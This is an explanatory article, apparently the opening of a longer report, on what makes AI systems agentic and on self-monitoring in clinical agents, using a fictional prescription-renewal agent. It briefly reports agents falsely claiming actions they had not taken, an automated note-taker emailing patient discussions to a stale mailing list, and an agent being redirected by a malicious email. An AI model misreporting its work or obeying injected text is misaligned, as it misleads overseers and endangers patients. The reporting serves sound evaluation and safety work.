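# What makes an AI system agentic, and how reliable self-monitoring is as a safeguard

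## What an AI agent is and how one works

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, choosing an action and observing the result. Chess engines and self-driving cars fit that description, but today the word usually means a system built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent can take an instruction like "find out why the insurer rejected this bill, and fix it", then open files, search databases and send messages for minutes or hours until it finishes or something stops it. People disagree about how much independence a system needs to count as an agent.

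This independence gives people less chance to step in before harm occurs. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, rates agents' failures as riskier than a chatbot's. One common safeguard is self-monitoring, in which the same model that does the work also assesses its own answers, reasoning, progress or competence. The rationale is that a system that can tell when it is unsure can stop or call a person.

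### The model and the software around it

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights each time a prediction is off. Further training then steers the model towards useful behaviour. The trained model takes in text and produces text in response. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, notes that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it responds to one prompt and then stops.

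The output also varies. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, notes that the model samples its answer afresh on every call, so the same request can lead to different results on different days. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has only about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row.

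A tool is any function outside the model that the model can request, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends email. The model cannot run the tool itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and the inputs. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This exchange is called a tool call, and it allows a program that only produces text to take actions such as moving money or ordering medicines.

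The software that handles all this is called the scaffold. It calls the model, carries out the tool calls, stores the necessary information and determines when to stop. Many engineers call it a "harness". Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs the loop, while Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Here, "scaffold" means everything around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to run in.

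*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how engineers build agents, divides this software into six components:

- an interface for observations
- a manager for the model's context
- the control loop
- an interface for actions
- a store for files and the state of the work
- a layer for verification and governance

The model proposes the next step. The scaffold determines what the model sees, what it can do, what carries over to the next step and how errors are detected. A poor scaffold can therefore make a good model perform badly. *Phronix* observes that the agent has to reconstruct from scratch whatever the scaffold leaves out of the prompt.

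A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Short-term memory is the text in that window during a single run, including the conversation, tool results and earlier reasoning. Long-term memory is stored outside the model, in files or a database, and the scaffold retrieves pieces of it when they seem relevant. If a patient mentioned an allergy in a chat last year, the model can use this information only if the scaffold finds that passage and puts it back in the window.

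An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it observed, reasoned and did on one task. It may well contain false statements by the agent. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says in its last message that the flight is booked. The message is part of the trajectory, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation, so checking whether the agent succeeded requires looking in the database.

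### A prescription renewal, step by step

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent loop as three repeated steps: planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome. By its definition, a system without this loop is not an agent. Other descriptions add a step in which the agent checks how it is doing. The three-step loop does not guarantee this check, which happens if the scaffold calls for it or if training has made the model likely to do it unprompted.

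This fictional example shows the steps at work, though Utah has a real pilot of AI prescription renewal. A clinic runs an agent that handles requests to renew routine medicines. A 58-year-old man asks for three more months of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine. The drug can impair the kidneys in some patients and raise blood potassium, so the clinic requires a kidney test within the past 12 months. The agent has five tools. It can read the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, medicines, results and notes. It can also message the patient, order a blood test, send a renewal to the pharmacy, or pass the case to a clinician.

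**Observing.** The scaffold gives the model the man's request, the clinic's rules and a description of each tool. The model uses a tool call to request his record, and the scaffold returns his diagnoses, medicines and test results. The last kidney test was normal, but it is 14 months old. Perception here means reducing a long file to the few facts that matter for the task. It can fail without any sign. If another hospital's result is in the file as a scanned letter, and the tool returns only the table of results, the model never receives it.

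**Planning.** The model now writes out what to do. The test is two months overdue under the clinic's rule. Renewing anyway could harm the man if his kidneys have worsened, but refusing could leave him without tablets and let his blood pressure rise. A sensible next step is to ask him some questions, since that takes little effort. "Planning" is a convenient word for this and doesn't imply any theory about the model's mind. Reid and colleagues say that an agent plans when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if they came from a human.

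**Acting.** The agent sends the man a message asking about new symptoms, new medicines and any recent tests elsewhere. He replies that he feels well and has started no new medicines. Another hospital took blood in the spring, he says, but he doesn't know why. The scaffold adds his reply to the context window as a new observation, and the loop begins again.

**Checking.** Self-monitoring happens when the agent checks whether it knows enough to renew. The model might note in its reasoning that nobody has seen a recent kidney result. It might also give a confidence report, which is a stated probability of being right, such as "90% sure that renewal is appropriate". The spring blood test may or may not have covered kidney function. If the model mistakenly read the man's remark as proof of a recent normal test, it now has to catch its own mistake.

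### The action gate

The agent can now renew the prescription, order a new test, or escalate, which means handing the case to a person. It has reached the action gate, the point before an action at which the system decides whether to act, gather more information or escalate. So far the agent has only read and asked questions, so an error would have wasted only a little time, but once the renewal reaches the pharmacy, the man could be taking the tablets by evening.

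Every option has a drawback. A blood test means a trip to the clinic and a delay. Escalation takes a clinician's time, and an agent that escalated every request would save no work. A good gate therefore has to let the safe renewals through as well as hold back the others.

Several things can operate the gate. The scaffold can include approval checkpoints, as Reid and colleagues describe, where the agent waits until a person agrees. It can also apply a fixed rule, such as blocking the renewal if the last kidney test is more than 12 months old. Both are outside checks, meaning that something other than the model doing the work makes the assessment. A rule about dates is easy to run, and plausible reasoning can't change its result. But it doesn't take the spring blood test into account, and it will miss any danger that nobody thought to write a rule for. The model's own judgement could in principle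 cover those unforeseen cases, which is much of its appeal.

According to *VReAct* (2026), a paper on verification in agents, most deployed frameworks amount to a loop with a list of tools attached, which runs until the agent decides it has finished. Nothing outside the loop can reject the output, and an agent that gets stuck keeps issuing actions instead of reporting failure. The paper finds that where any checking exists, the agent checks itself, which earlier research had reported to fail. *VReAct* argues for a rival design with separate verification, but its description of the ordinary agent loop matches the other accounts. Reid and colleagues also list misstated confidence among the common faults of language models.

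The problem is harder in medicine than in programming, the field where agents have advanced fastest. Reid and colleagues explain that software suits agents because a program can test the output and errors surface quickly. Agents struggle more in fields such as law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge whether the work is right. The prescription renewal is closer to law. No test immediately shows that a prescription is wrong, and kidney damage may show up months later in a blood result that the agent never receives. The check beforehand matters more because so few errors are corrected afterwards.

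The renewal case raises two questions. The first is which of the agent's capacities make it agentic, since it perceived, planned, acted and monitored itself. Without the self-check, the system would still read the record, choose a step and send the prescription. The second is whether anyone can trust the check the agent runs on itself before the prescription goes out.

### Agents in hospitals in 2026

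Healthcare organisations use agents far more for administration than for clinical work. TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* reports a 2026 survey of 226 executives at care providers, insurers and drug companies, run by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners and the consultancy Bain. Of the respondents' organisations, 67% used semi- or fully autonomous agents for billing and payment, 49% for front-office work and 4% for clinical work.

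Hospitals use agents for some very large administrative jobs. Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals based in Salt Lake City, has an agent that sorts every incoming IT ticket, more than 150,000 in five months, its chief digital officer told the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. Other agents there cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. A misrouted ticket is a nuisance that someone soon corrects. An executive at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago told the same publication that "we're still in the first inning" for high-stakes clinical work. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents to follow up with discharged patients and to handle testing before surgery, but only in the departments that started with them.

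It is harder to say how many health systems use agents at all. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* presents research, published in January 2026, in which 43% of responding executives were piloting or testing agents and only 3% had them in live workflows. A third had no plans to explore agents within the next one to two years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*. By October, agents were in production at 28% of organisations and in pilots at another 44%, according to a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata, reported by Bettelheim (2026) in *Health care's emerging risk*. Some of the increase is probably real growth, but the two surveys questioned different sorts of people, and both sponsors sell products in this market, so the difference between 3% and 28% is not a reliable measure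 of that growth.

Official counts may also miss a lot of use, since 72% of respondents to the Imprivata survey said AI tools or agents were being adopted without formal IT approval. As an example of what this can lead to, Bettelheim recounts that in 2024 an automated note-taker joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through an old calendar invitation and transcribed a discussion of seven patients. With no action gate to stop it, the note-taker then emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

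Regulation, liability and thin evidence each explain part of the delay on the clinical side. TechTarget reports that in the Bessemer and Bain survey, 36% of providers had postponed or cancelled clinical AI projects because of regulatory uncertainty, and about half named legal exposure as a barrier to full deployment. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found the research concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise calls the evidence for reliable autonomous clinical agents early-stage. It cites a 2025 test of 300 tasks in a simulated electronic health record, where the best model had a 69.7% success rate, though much stronger models have appeared since.

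Ambient scribes, the most widely adopted clinical AI, do far less on their own. They listen to a consultation and draft the note, but leave prescribing to the doctor. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of hospitals that use Epic, a widely used electronic health record system, had adopted one.

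## Which systems count as agentic

Nearly every definition of an AI agent requires it to perceive something, act on something and pursue a goal. Researchers disagree about what else an agent needs, so an ordinary thermostat counts as an agent under one definition but not another. They would also disagree about whether working without supervision is part of what makes the prescription-renewal agent agentic.

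### The classical agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest and broadest is from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that people can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through effectors". A sensor can be a camera or a database query, and an effector can be a motor or a tool call. Even a thermostat fits this definition, with a thermometer as its sensor and a switch as its effector.

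Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, set a higher bar. What they call the weak notion of agency has four properties:

- autonomy: the system runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes
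- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal

Their stronger notion adds that designers describe or build the system in terms that normally apply to people, such as belief and intention.

*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) defines an agent as a system that is situated, autonomous and flexible. A situated system takes input from an environment and can change it. A thermostat is situated and autonomous but does not qualify because it is not flexible. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, does not qualify because it had no direct contact with any environment. A user typed in the information and received advice in return.

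### Agenticness as a matter of degree

By 2023, language models had made a yes-or-no line harder to draw. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, saw no clear boundary between "agents" and models like GPT-4. They proposed to speak of agenticness instead, which they define as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". It has four components:

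- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity is how complicated the surroundings can be before the system stops succeeding. Long tasks, many tools and several interested parties all add to it.
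- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Rule-based customer service software has less of it than human staff.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little human intervention. Many later writers simply call this autonomy, among them Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*.

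Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, human-like manners and having a body. By their measure, many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure degrees of agency by grading a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They call the four scores its agentic profile. Efficacy is the power to change things, and it depends on the size of the effect and where it happens. A system with minor effects scores 1 for efficacy inside a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out what it suggests, and 3 if it acts on physical objects directly. A system that can only observe scores 0 in all three settings.

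AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it cannot affect anything beyond the game. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for both. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 3 for goal complexity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one point higher on each. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between them gives a rough idea of what tools and stronger reasoning add.

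Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as a dimension of agency, so a renewal agent that handles only blood-pressure tablets scores lower for being narrow. Shavit and colleagues treat breadth of ability as separate from agency, although their goal-complexity component includes the range of goals a system can achieve.

### How a system arrives at its actions

Other researchers look at the mechanism behind the behaviour. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a paper from IBM, define "functional agency" by three conditions:

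- The system generates actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
- It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- When that relationship changes, it adapts its behaviour so as to maintain or improve its performance.

Miehling and colleagues don't count thermostats as agentic because a thermostat has no representation of what its switch does, so it can't adjust when the switch starts doing something else. If an electrician wired one to a cooler by mistake, it would turn the cooler on when the room got cold and leave it running as the room got colder. A driverless car qualifies because it models how steering and braking change its position and speed, and adapts its driving to conditions.

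They also treat functional agency as a spectrum. They place a plain language model on it but rate its grasp of outcomes as low, because in their view it holds only correlations between prompts and responses. They were judging the models of early 2025.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) begins with four properties of agentic systems. They persist over time and accumulate state, autonomously decide when to act, pursue goals, and work in open environments, where nobody has supplied a complete model of what each tool does or what each observation means.

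Foster concedes that older software has some or all of these properties. For example, a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a chosen state, runs for months and acts unprompted. But it follows corrective steps that a developer wrote before deployment, while an agent works out its steps as it runs. Foster calls this policy generation, where a policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does.

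Foster describes an agent as a tuple (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*). *G* is the goal, which may be incomplete or change over time. Π is the policy generator, *M* is memory that persists across interactions, and *E* is the set of actions the agent can take and observations it can receive. Foster offers this as a conceptual breakdown and leaves a full mathematical model to later work. Π matters most, and it comes in degrees. Foster's scale runs from a fixed procedure to a policy with adjustable parameters, then to a planner that searches a model its engineers built, and finally to a generator that can handle tools and situations nobody modelled in advance.

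The distinction matters for testing. A clinic can read every branch of a fixed renewal rule before switching it on. The renewal agent doesn't plan how to handle a patient's request until the request arrives, so the clinic can only try the agent on many cases and hope that later ones are similar.

### Clinical definitions

Medical researchers have written their own definitions. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, call a system agentic when it pursues an explicit goal through repeated interaction with its environment and keeps track of its state. They require five capabilities: planning towards the goal, keeping some context or memory, choosing tools or actions, assessing interim results, and adjusting what it does next. They add that using external tools, several agents or a chain of model calls doesn't by itself make a system agentic.

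The renewal agent has all five capabilities. It planned around an overdue kidney test, kept the patient's reply in its context window, picked the messaging tool, assessed his answer and used it to choose the next step. The requirement to assess interim results comes close to self-monitoring, though judging a test result differs from judging one's own competence.

A shorter review by Ardic (2026), *Clinical AI agents*, lists planning, interaction with tools and adaptation to intermediate results as features of agents. It treats memory as helpful but not essential in every system. The two reviews differ little on this point, since Baydili and colleagues accept context alone as memory, and any agent that adapts to an earlier result needs at least a record of that result. Foster requires more, because *M* has to persist beyond a single exchange. The renewal agent meets that condition if its scaffold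 saves the case until the patient replies a day later.

### Agency and autonomy

Baydili and colleagues assess autonomy separately, by how much control and oversight people keep. Ardic likewise describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a system capability.

Two examples show why it is useful to separate autonomy from planning. A closed-loop insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin, even while the patient sleeps. It has a lot of autonomy but does almost no planning. If the clinic required a clinician to approve every message, test and renewal that the renewal agent proposes, the agent would have little autonomy left, but it would still plan, choose tools and adapt.

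This approval requirement makes the renewal agent less agentic under the graded schemes, because both Shavit et al. and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count independence as a component. It makes no difference under the clinical definition, which is probably the better guide for a hospital. An agent that needs approval can still make planning errors, although somebody has a chance to catch them.

The word "autonomy" has several meanings. To Shavit and colleagues it would mean working without supervision, and to Foster it means deciding when to act. Some philosophers mean something much stronger, the capacity to set one's own goals. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends, and functional agency requires only autonomy in means. The clinic gives the renewal agent the job of handling requests, and the agent chooses how to handle each one.

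Foster also separates capability from authority. An agent may have a tool that can send prescriptions but not have permission to use it for every patient. Baydili and colleagues similarly write that drafting a set of orders for approval and placing them autonomously are different levels of agency, though "levels of autonomy" would have been more consistent with their own definition.

### Six hard cases

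The definitions give different results when applied to real systems such as a sepsis alert, a chatbot and a fixed pipeline of models. The sepsis alert scans patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff. The chatbot has no tools and no memory between conversations. In the pipeline, one model summarises a hospital letter, another extracts the medicines and a third drafts a reply, always in that order.

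| System | Perceives and acts (Russell and Norvig) | Agenticness (Shavit and colleagues) | Functional agency (Miehling and colleagues) | Generates its own policy (Foster) | Clinical definition (Baydili and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Very low | No | No | No |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Yes | Low, apart from independence | Partly | No | No |
| Sepsis alert | Yes | Low | No | No | No |
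| Chatbot without tools | Arguably | Mixed: broad goals, little independence | To a low degree | No | No |
| Fixed multi-step pipeline | Yes | Low adaptability | Doubtful | No | No |
| Renewal agent | Yes | Higher, but less with approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts come from the papers that proposed the definitions. For example, Miehling and colleagues exclude thermostats, and Baydili and colleagues exclude fixed pipelines. Other verdicts are arguable because they apply a definition's wording to a device that its paper didn't discuss.

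The insulin pump is the hardest case to classify. Many pumps predict where a patient's glucose is heading and adjust to recent insulin needs, which looks like a model of outcomes combined with adaptation. Foster classifies adaptive controllers of this kind as non-agentic because they only adjust numbers inside a formula whose structure never changes. If insulin leaks from the tube, glucose rises and the pump may deliver more, since its formula has no term for a leak. A non-agentic device can still be dangerous, since an insulin overdose can kill.

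The sepsis alert resembles a small program that Jennings and colleagues described in 1998, which watches an inbox and displays an icon when mail arrives. They called the program situated and autonomous but not an agent. A sepsis alert may use a far more sophisticated model, but it estimates a patient's risk and doesn't choose what to do about it.

Whether a chatbot counts as agentic depends on the definition and on which features are switched on. Flehmig and colleagues say that ChatGPT alone is not agentic, whereas Miehling and colleagues attribute some functional agency to a language model even without added tools. Many chatbots can now search the web, run code and remember earlier conversations, and with those features switched on, they can meet even the strict definitions.

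Companies that sell agents differ on whether a fixed pipeline counts as one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which a pipeline could satisfy. In Anthropic's definition, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which a pipeline with a fixed order does not do.

### Undefined terms and marketing labels

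Every definition in the table except Russell and Norvig's relies on the word "goal" or a near-synonym, and critics object that nobody has defined it. Miehling and colleagues repeat a complaint from 2009 that many accounts of agency "rely on additional undefined terms" such as sensing, action and goal, but their own first condition refers to "some objective". Shavit and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that one can model an agentic system as having goals, including goals that somebody else gave it.

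Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs words like "believes" and "wants". A light switch doesn't meet this definition, though they quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently describe a switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want it to. That description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because anyone who understands the wiring has a simpler explanation.

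That answer awkwardly makes agency depend partly on who is describing the system. An engineer who knows the pump's formula doesn't need such words, while a patient might find them natural. Other definitions leave out goals altogether. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. But a definition without goals doesn't cover what the system is trying to bring about, which is what a hospital most wants to know.

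The word "agency" is also a problem because philosophers commonly define it as the capacity to act intentionally, and many tie intention to mental states. According to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), "agentic" is more flexible because it can refer to particular properties of each system. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, prefers "agenticness" to "agency" for a similar reason. In practice, the objection about goals is weaker for the renewal agent than for the light switch, because the clinic wrote the agent's goal into its instructions and can check the outcome against it.

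The other objection, an old one, is that "agentic" is partly a sales term. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Their article also reported a consultancy's forecast that the agent industry would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Jennings and colleagues worried about a backlash against over-hyped agents. More recently, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) found stark differences between definitions, and product descriptions ambiguous enough to cover a system that only answers prompts.

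Researchers also use the word "agent" inconsistently. Bent describes two papers from the same AI conference with "agents" in their titles. One is about connecting several language models to make medical decisions, and the other is about training programs to play games such as hide-and-seek. Loose usage also makes adoption surveys hard to interpret, since one hospital may count a fixed billing pipeline as an agent and another may not.

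Governments have not settled which systems count as agentic. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, apparently the only one of its kind at the time of Raji and Bashir's review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). The framework describes agentic systems as those that use agents to plan across multiple steps towards specified objectives, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

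### What a graded profile tells a hospital

A hospital can ask useful questions about an AI system without first settling the definition of "agentic". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each grade to a level of oversight. A system at autonomy level 1, which automates a single task, may need only periodic review. A system at level 4, which does everything itself in certain circumstances, may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

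For the renewal agent, such a profile might lead to these checks:

- On autonomy, the clinic should establish who approves a renewal. If clinicians approve each one, it should check that they have time to read the case. If the agent sends routine renewals itself, somebody needs to be able to stop one before the pharmacy hands over the tablets.
- On efficacy, the clinic should list which tools change something outside the agent, such as the one that sends renewals.
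- On goal complexity, it should test each step as well as the final answer. Baydili and colleagues warn that an early mistake, such as opening the wrong patient's record, can spread through everything that follows.
- On generality, it should find out which medicines and patients the tests covered, and block the rest.

These answers can change even if the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools or a new setting can alter a profile significantly, so a clinic that gives its agent permission to change doses should go through the list again.

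*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agentic AI and the law, argues that definitions built on words such as "reasons" and "decides" lead regulators to police a system's judgement calls instead of the permissions and access controls that limit its actions. This is a good argument for starting with the list of tools. But permissions aren't enough, because an agent allowed to renew lisinopril can still renew it for the wrong patient. The paper also counts an agent's written instructions among its strict limits, which is too optimistic. Foster notes that an agent interprets outside text with the same machinery it uses for instructions, so a malicious email can redirect it.

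Lassiter and Bent have collected tests for five dimensions of agenticness and find their coverage limited or inconsistent in places. One measure of tool use awards 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with seven good uses, two misuses and one missed tool in ten opportunities would score 0.45. Sending a patient an unnecessary message and writing a dangerous prescription would lose the agent the same 1 point, since both count as misuse.

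It is also unclear which dimensions matter most for reliability. Flehmig and colleagues argue that environmental complexity and adaptability affect it directly, and that autonomy may not. Their conclusion depends on measuring reliability as the share of tasks a system completes correctly. A clinic also cares about what happens after an error, and autonomy largely determines whether a person sees a bad prescription renewal before the patient takes the medication.

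Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their efficacy grades as rough guides that need refinement for each sector. Even with refined scales, none of the four grades in a profile would measure how often a system is right or whether it can tell when it is wrong, so two renewal agents with identical profiles could pose very different risks to patients.

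## How agents take in and combine data from several sources

Two renewal agents with the same profile can still base their decisions on very different data. One might see only a list of past pharmacy fills, while the other sees the patient's whole record. Hanna and Medford (2025), in *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator*, list vital signs, test results, notes and even camera feeds among the inputs a hospital agent may perceive.

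Perception turns such inputs into a state, a description of the situation compact enough for the model to reason about. The renewal agent's state is mostly text in the context window: who the patient is, what medications he takes, what his last tests showed and what he has just told the agent.

### From raw data to a state

Each type of data needs its own treatment. Xu and colleagues describe how healthcare agents handle the main ones:

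- **Records:** The agent writes a database query, and the database returns rows of diagnoses, prescriptions or results. A faulty query returns the wrong rows, which can look just like the right ones.
- **Notes:** The agent rebuilds a timeline from entries that different clinicians wrote over many years. In one example, a family doctor noted forgetfulness ten years ago, a patient's wife told a neurologist five years ago that he was getting lost, and a psychiatrist noted apathy two years ago. Each item keeps its time and source.
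- **Images:** A neural network called an encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers. Pathology slides are so large that some agents inspect a coarse overview first and then zoom in on selected regions.
- **Signals:** A heart tracing or a fitness tracker produces more numbers than a language model handles well, so the agent writes code to summarise them. When a user asks "Am I getting more fit recently?", one research agent selects three months of activity data, computes the average running speed for each week and fits a trend line.
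- **Conversation:** The agent has to keep track of what the patient said several turns ago and ask sensible follow-up questions. If the patient is speaking, transcription errors carry over into everything that follows.

All of these steps discard something. A trend line through weekly averages, for example, leaves out the one run that ended in chest pain.

*From assistance to autonomy* (Chen, Qin and Chen, 2026) describes ClinNoteAgents, a group of agents that extracts risk factors from hospital notes to predict which heart failure patients will return within 30 days. On 3,544 notes from 2,065 patients, it cut the text by 60% to 90% and preserved the predictive signal. Its "conditional accuracy" was above 90% for several vital signs, but that figure probably covers only the values it extracted and leaves out those it missed.

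### Three ways of combining sources

Suppose a hospital wants to use a patient's CT scan and health record to check for a blood clot in the lung.

One option is joint encoding, in which a single model takes in both the text and the scan. Software cuts the text into short pieces and the scan into small patches. Encoders turn each piece and patch into a list of numbers, all of the same length. The model processes these lists as one sequence, so each can affect how it interprets the others. For example, a faint shadow on the scan can count for more if the notes mention recent surgery. Baydili and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such a model, given chest X-rays and clinical measurements, outperformed single-source models on several tasks. The study used past cases, and the gain varied by task.

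Joint encoding makes errors hard to trace. Once a wrong lab value is part of a long sequence of numbers, nobody can easily tell how much it influenced the answer. Training also requires many cases that include every type of data, and Xu and colleagues report a shortage of datasets that link images, molecular data and outcomes. A patient without a scan may be unlike any case the model saw in training.

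Late fusion uses a separate model for each source and merges their outputs. The simplest merger is a weighted average:

*p* = *w* × *p*(scan) + (1 − *w*) × *p*(record)

If the scan model gives a 90% chance of a clot, the record model gives 20%, and the weights are equal, the result is 55%. Two models that both give 55% produce the same result. A doctor would want to treat these cases differently, because a large disagreement suggests that one source is wrong or incomplete, but the average hides the disagreement. Late fusion also misses the link between the shadow and the surgery, since neither model receives the other's data. But the system can still use one model when the other's source is missing.

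Late fusion still often improves predictions. Baydili and colleagues cite a 2020 study of lung clots in which it outperformed models that used only the scan or only the record. *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology*, a 2026 review, reports C-index scores for SurvPGC, which merges pathology, genetic and clinical data to predict cancer survival. The C-index is roughly the chance that a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies sooner. SurvPGC scored 0.70 in liver cancer, against 0.65 for an earlier model, and 0.70 in breast cancer, against 0.62. In colorectal cancer, it scored 0.68 against 0.64, but the scores varied so much between test rounds that the difference may be chance. All three comparisons used past cases from one public archive.

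Language models can also combine their opinions by debating. Chen and colleagues describe a system from MIT and Mass General Hospital in which a manager agent assigns specialist agents to a patient's note, and the specialists debate until they agree. On 420 notes, this system identified heart failure, acute kidney injury and sepsis better than single agents. The debates revealed conflicting evidence, though the agents sometimes fell into groupthink.

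The renewal agent queries its sources one by one through tools, reading each result before deciding what to request next. This makes it easy to see where each fact came from and lets the agent follow up a surprising result. But the agent sees only what its tools return in response to its requests. For instance, a scan may reach it only as a radiologist's two-line summary.

The agent can also accept a tool's output too readily. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 15 healthcare tools and had them talk to simulated patients with synthetic records in 1,200 scenarios. The weakest models often claimed to have taken actions they hadn't. The strongest failed on safety or workflow accuracy in only 1% to 3% of cases, and these failures were partly due to relying on tool outputs without verifying them.

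These methods can be combined. For example, a tool-using agent could call a late-fusion model to assess the risk of a clot and receive an estimate of 55%, with no sign that the two underlying models disagreed.

### When the sources disagree

The man who wants more lisinopril said that another hospital had tested his blood in the spring. Suppose that the hospital was in Canada and that the result has now reached the clinic's lab feed. It concerns creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work less well. The agent now has these entries:

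| Source | Entry | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine list | Lisinopril 20 mg once a day, active | Last edited 14 months ago |
| Lab feed | Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL | Blood drawn 14 months ago |
| Lab feed | Creatinine 124, no unit | Blood drawn 7 months ago, result arrived last week |
| Patient | Has taken half a tablet a day since the hospital visit, and thinks the blood test was fine | Today |

The agent should first confirm that the new result belongs to this man. Each hospital assigns its own patient numbers, so the agent has to compare details such as his full name, date of birth and address. If the name matches but the date of birth doesn't, the agent should leave the result out and ask a person to review it.

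The agent then needs the right date for the test. A lab result can carry the dates of the blood draw, the report and its arrival, but it reflects the state of his kidneys only at the time of the draw. An agent that used the arrival date would treat a seven-month-old test as a week old, and would keep accepting it under the clinic's 12-month rule for about seven months too long.

The agent also needs to convert units, because American labs usually report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and Canadian labs in micromoles per litre (µmol/L). One mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L, so 124 µmol/L is about 1.4 mg/dL, which is 27% higher than the earlier result. An agent that didn't convert the number might discard the only recent kidney test as a typing error.

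Guessing the unit is fairly safe here because no living patient has a creatinine of 124 mg/dL. It would be dangerous with glucose, because a reading of 20 is critically low in mg/dL but very high in millimoles per litre, the unit used in Canada, and the two conditions need opposite treatments.

The remaining question is provenance, meaning where each fact came from and who reported it. The medicine list is good evidence of what the clinic prescribed 14 months ago. The patient knows better than the list what he takes each day, but the lab is a better source than he is on his kidneys. Once each fact has a date and source, the list and the patient's account no longer conflict, because the dose could have changed since the list was made. He does still seem to be wrong about the blood test.

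None of the sources records that the hospital saw the raised creatinine and halved the man's dose, though that may well be what happened. If the agent adds "hospital reduced the dose" to its state without marking it as a guess, it will treat it as a fact in later steps. Renewing the old prescription could double what the man now takes. The agent should request the hospital's discharge letter or escalate.

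A fixed rule can force this pause. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) describes MEDIC, a system that standardises medication directions and halts its suggestion when the details conflict.

### Absent, unrecorded and stale values

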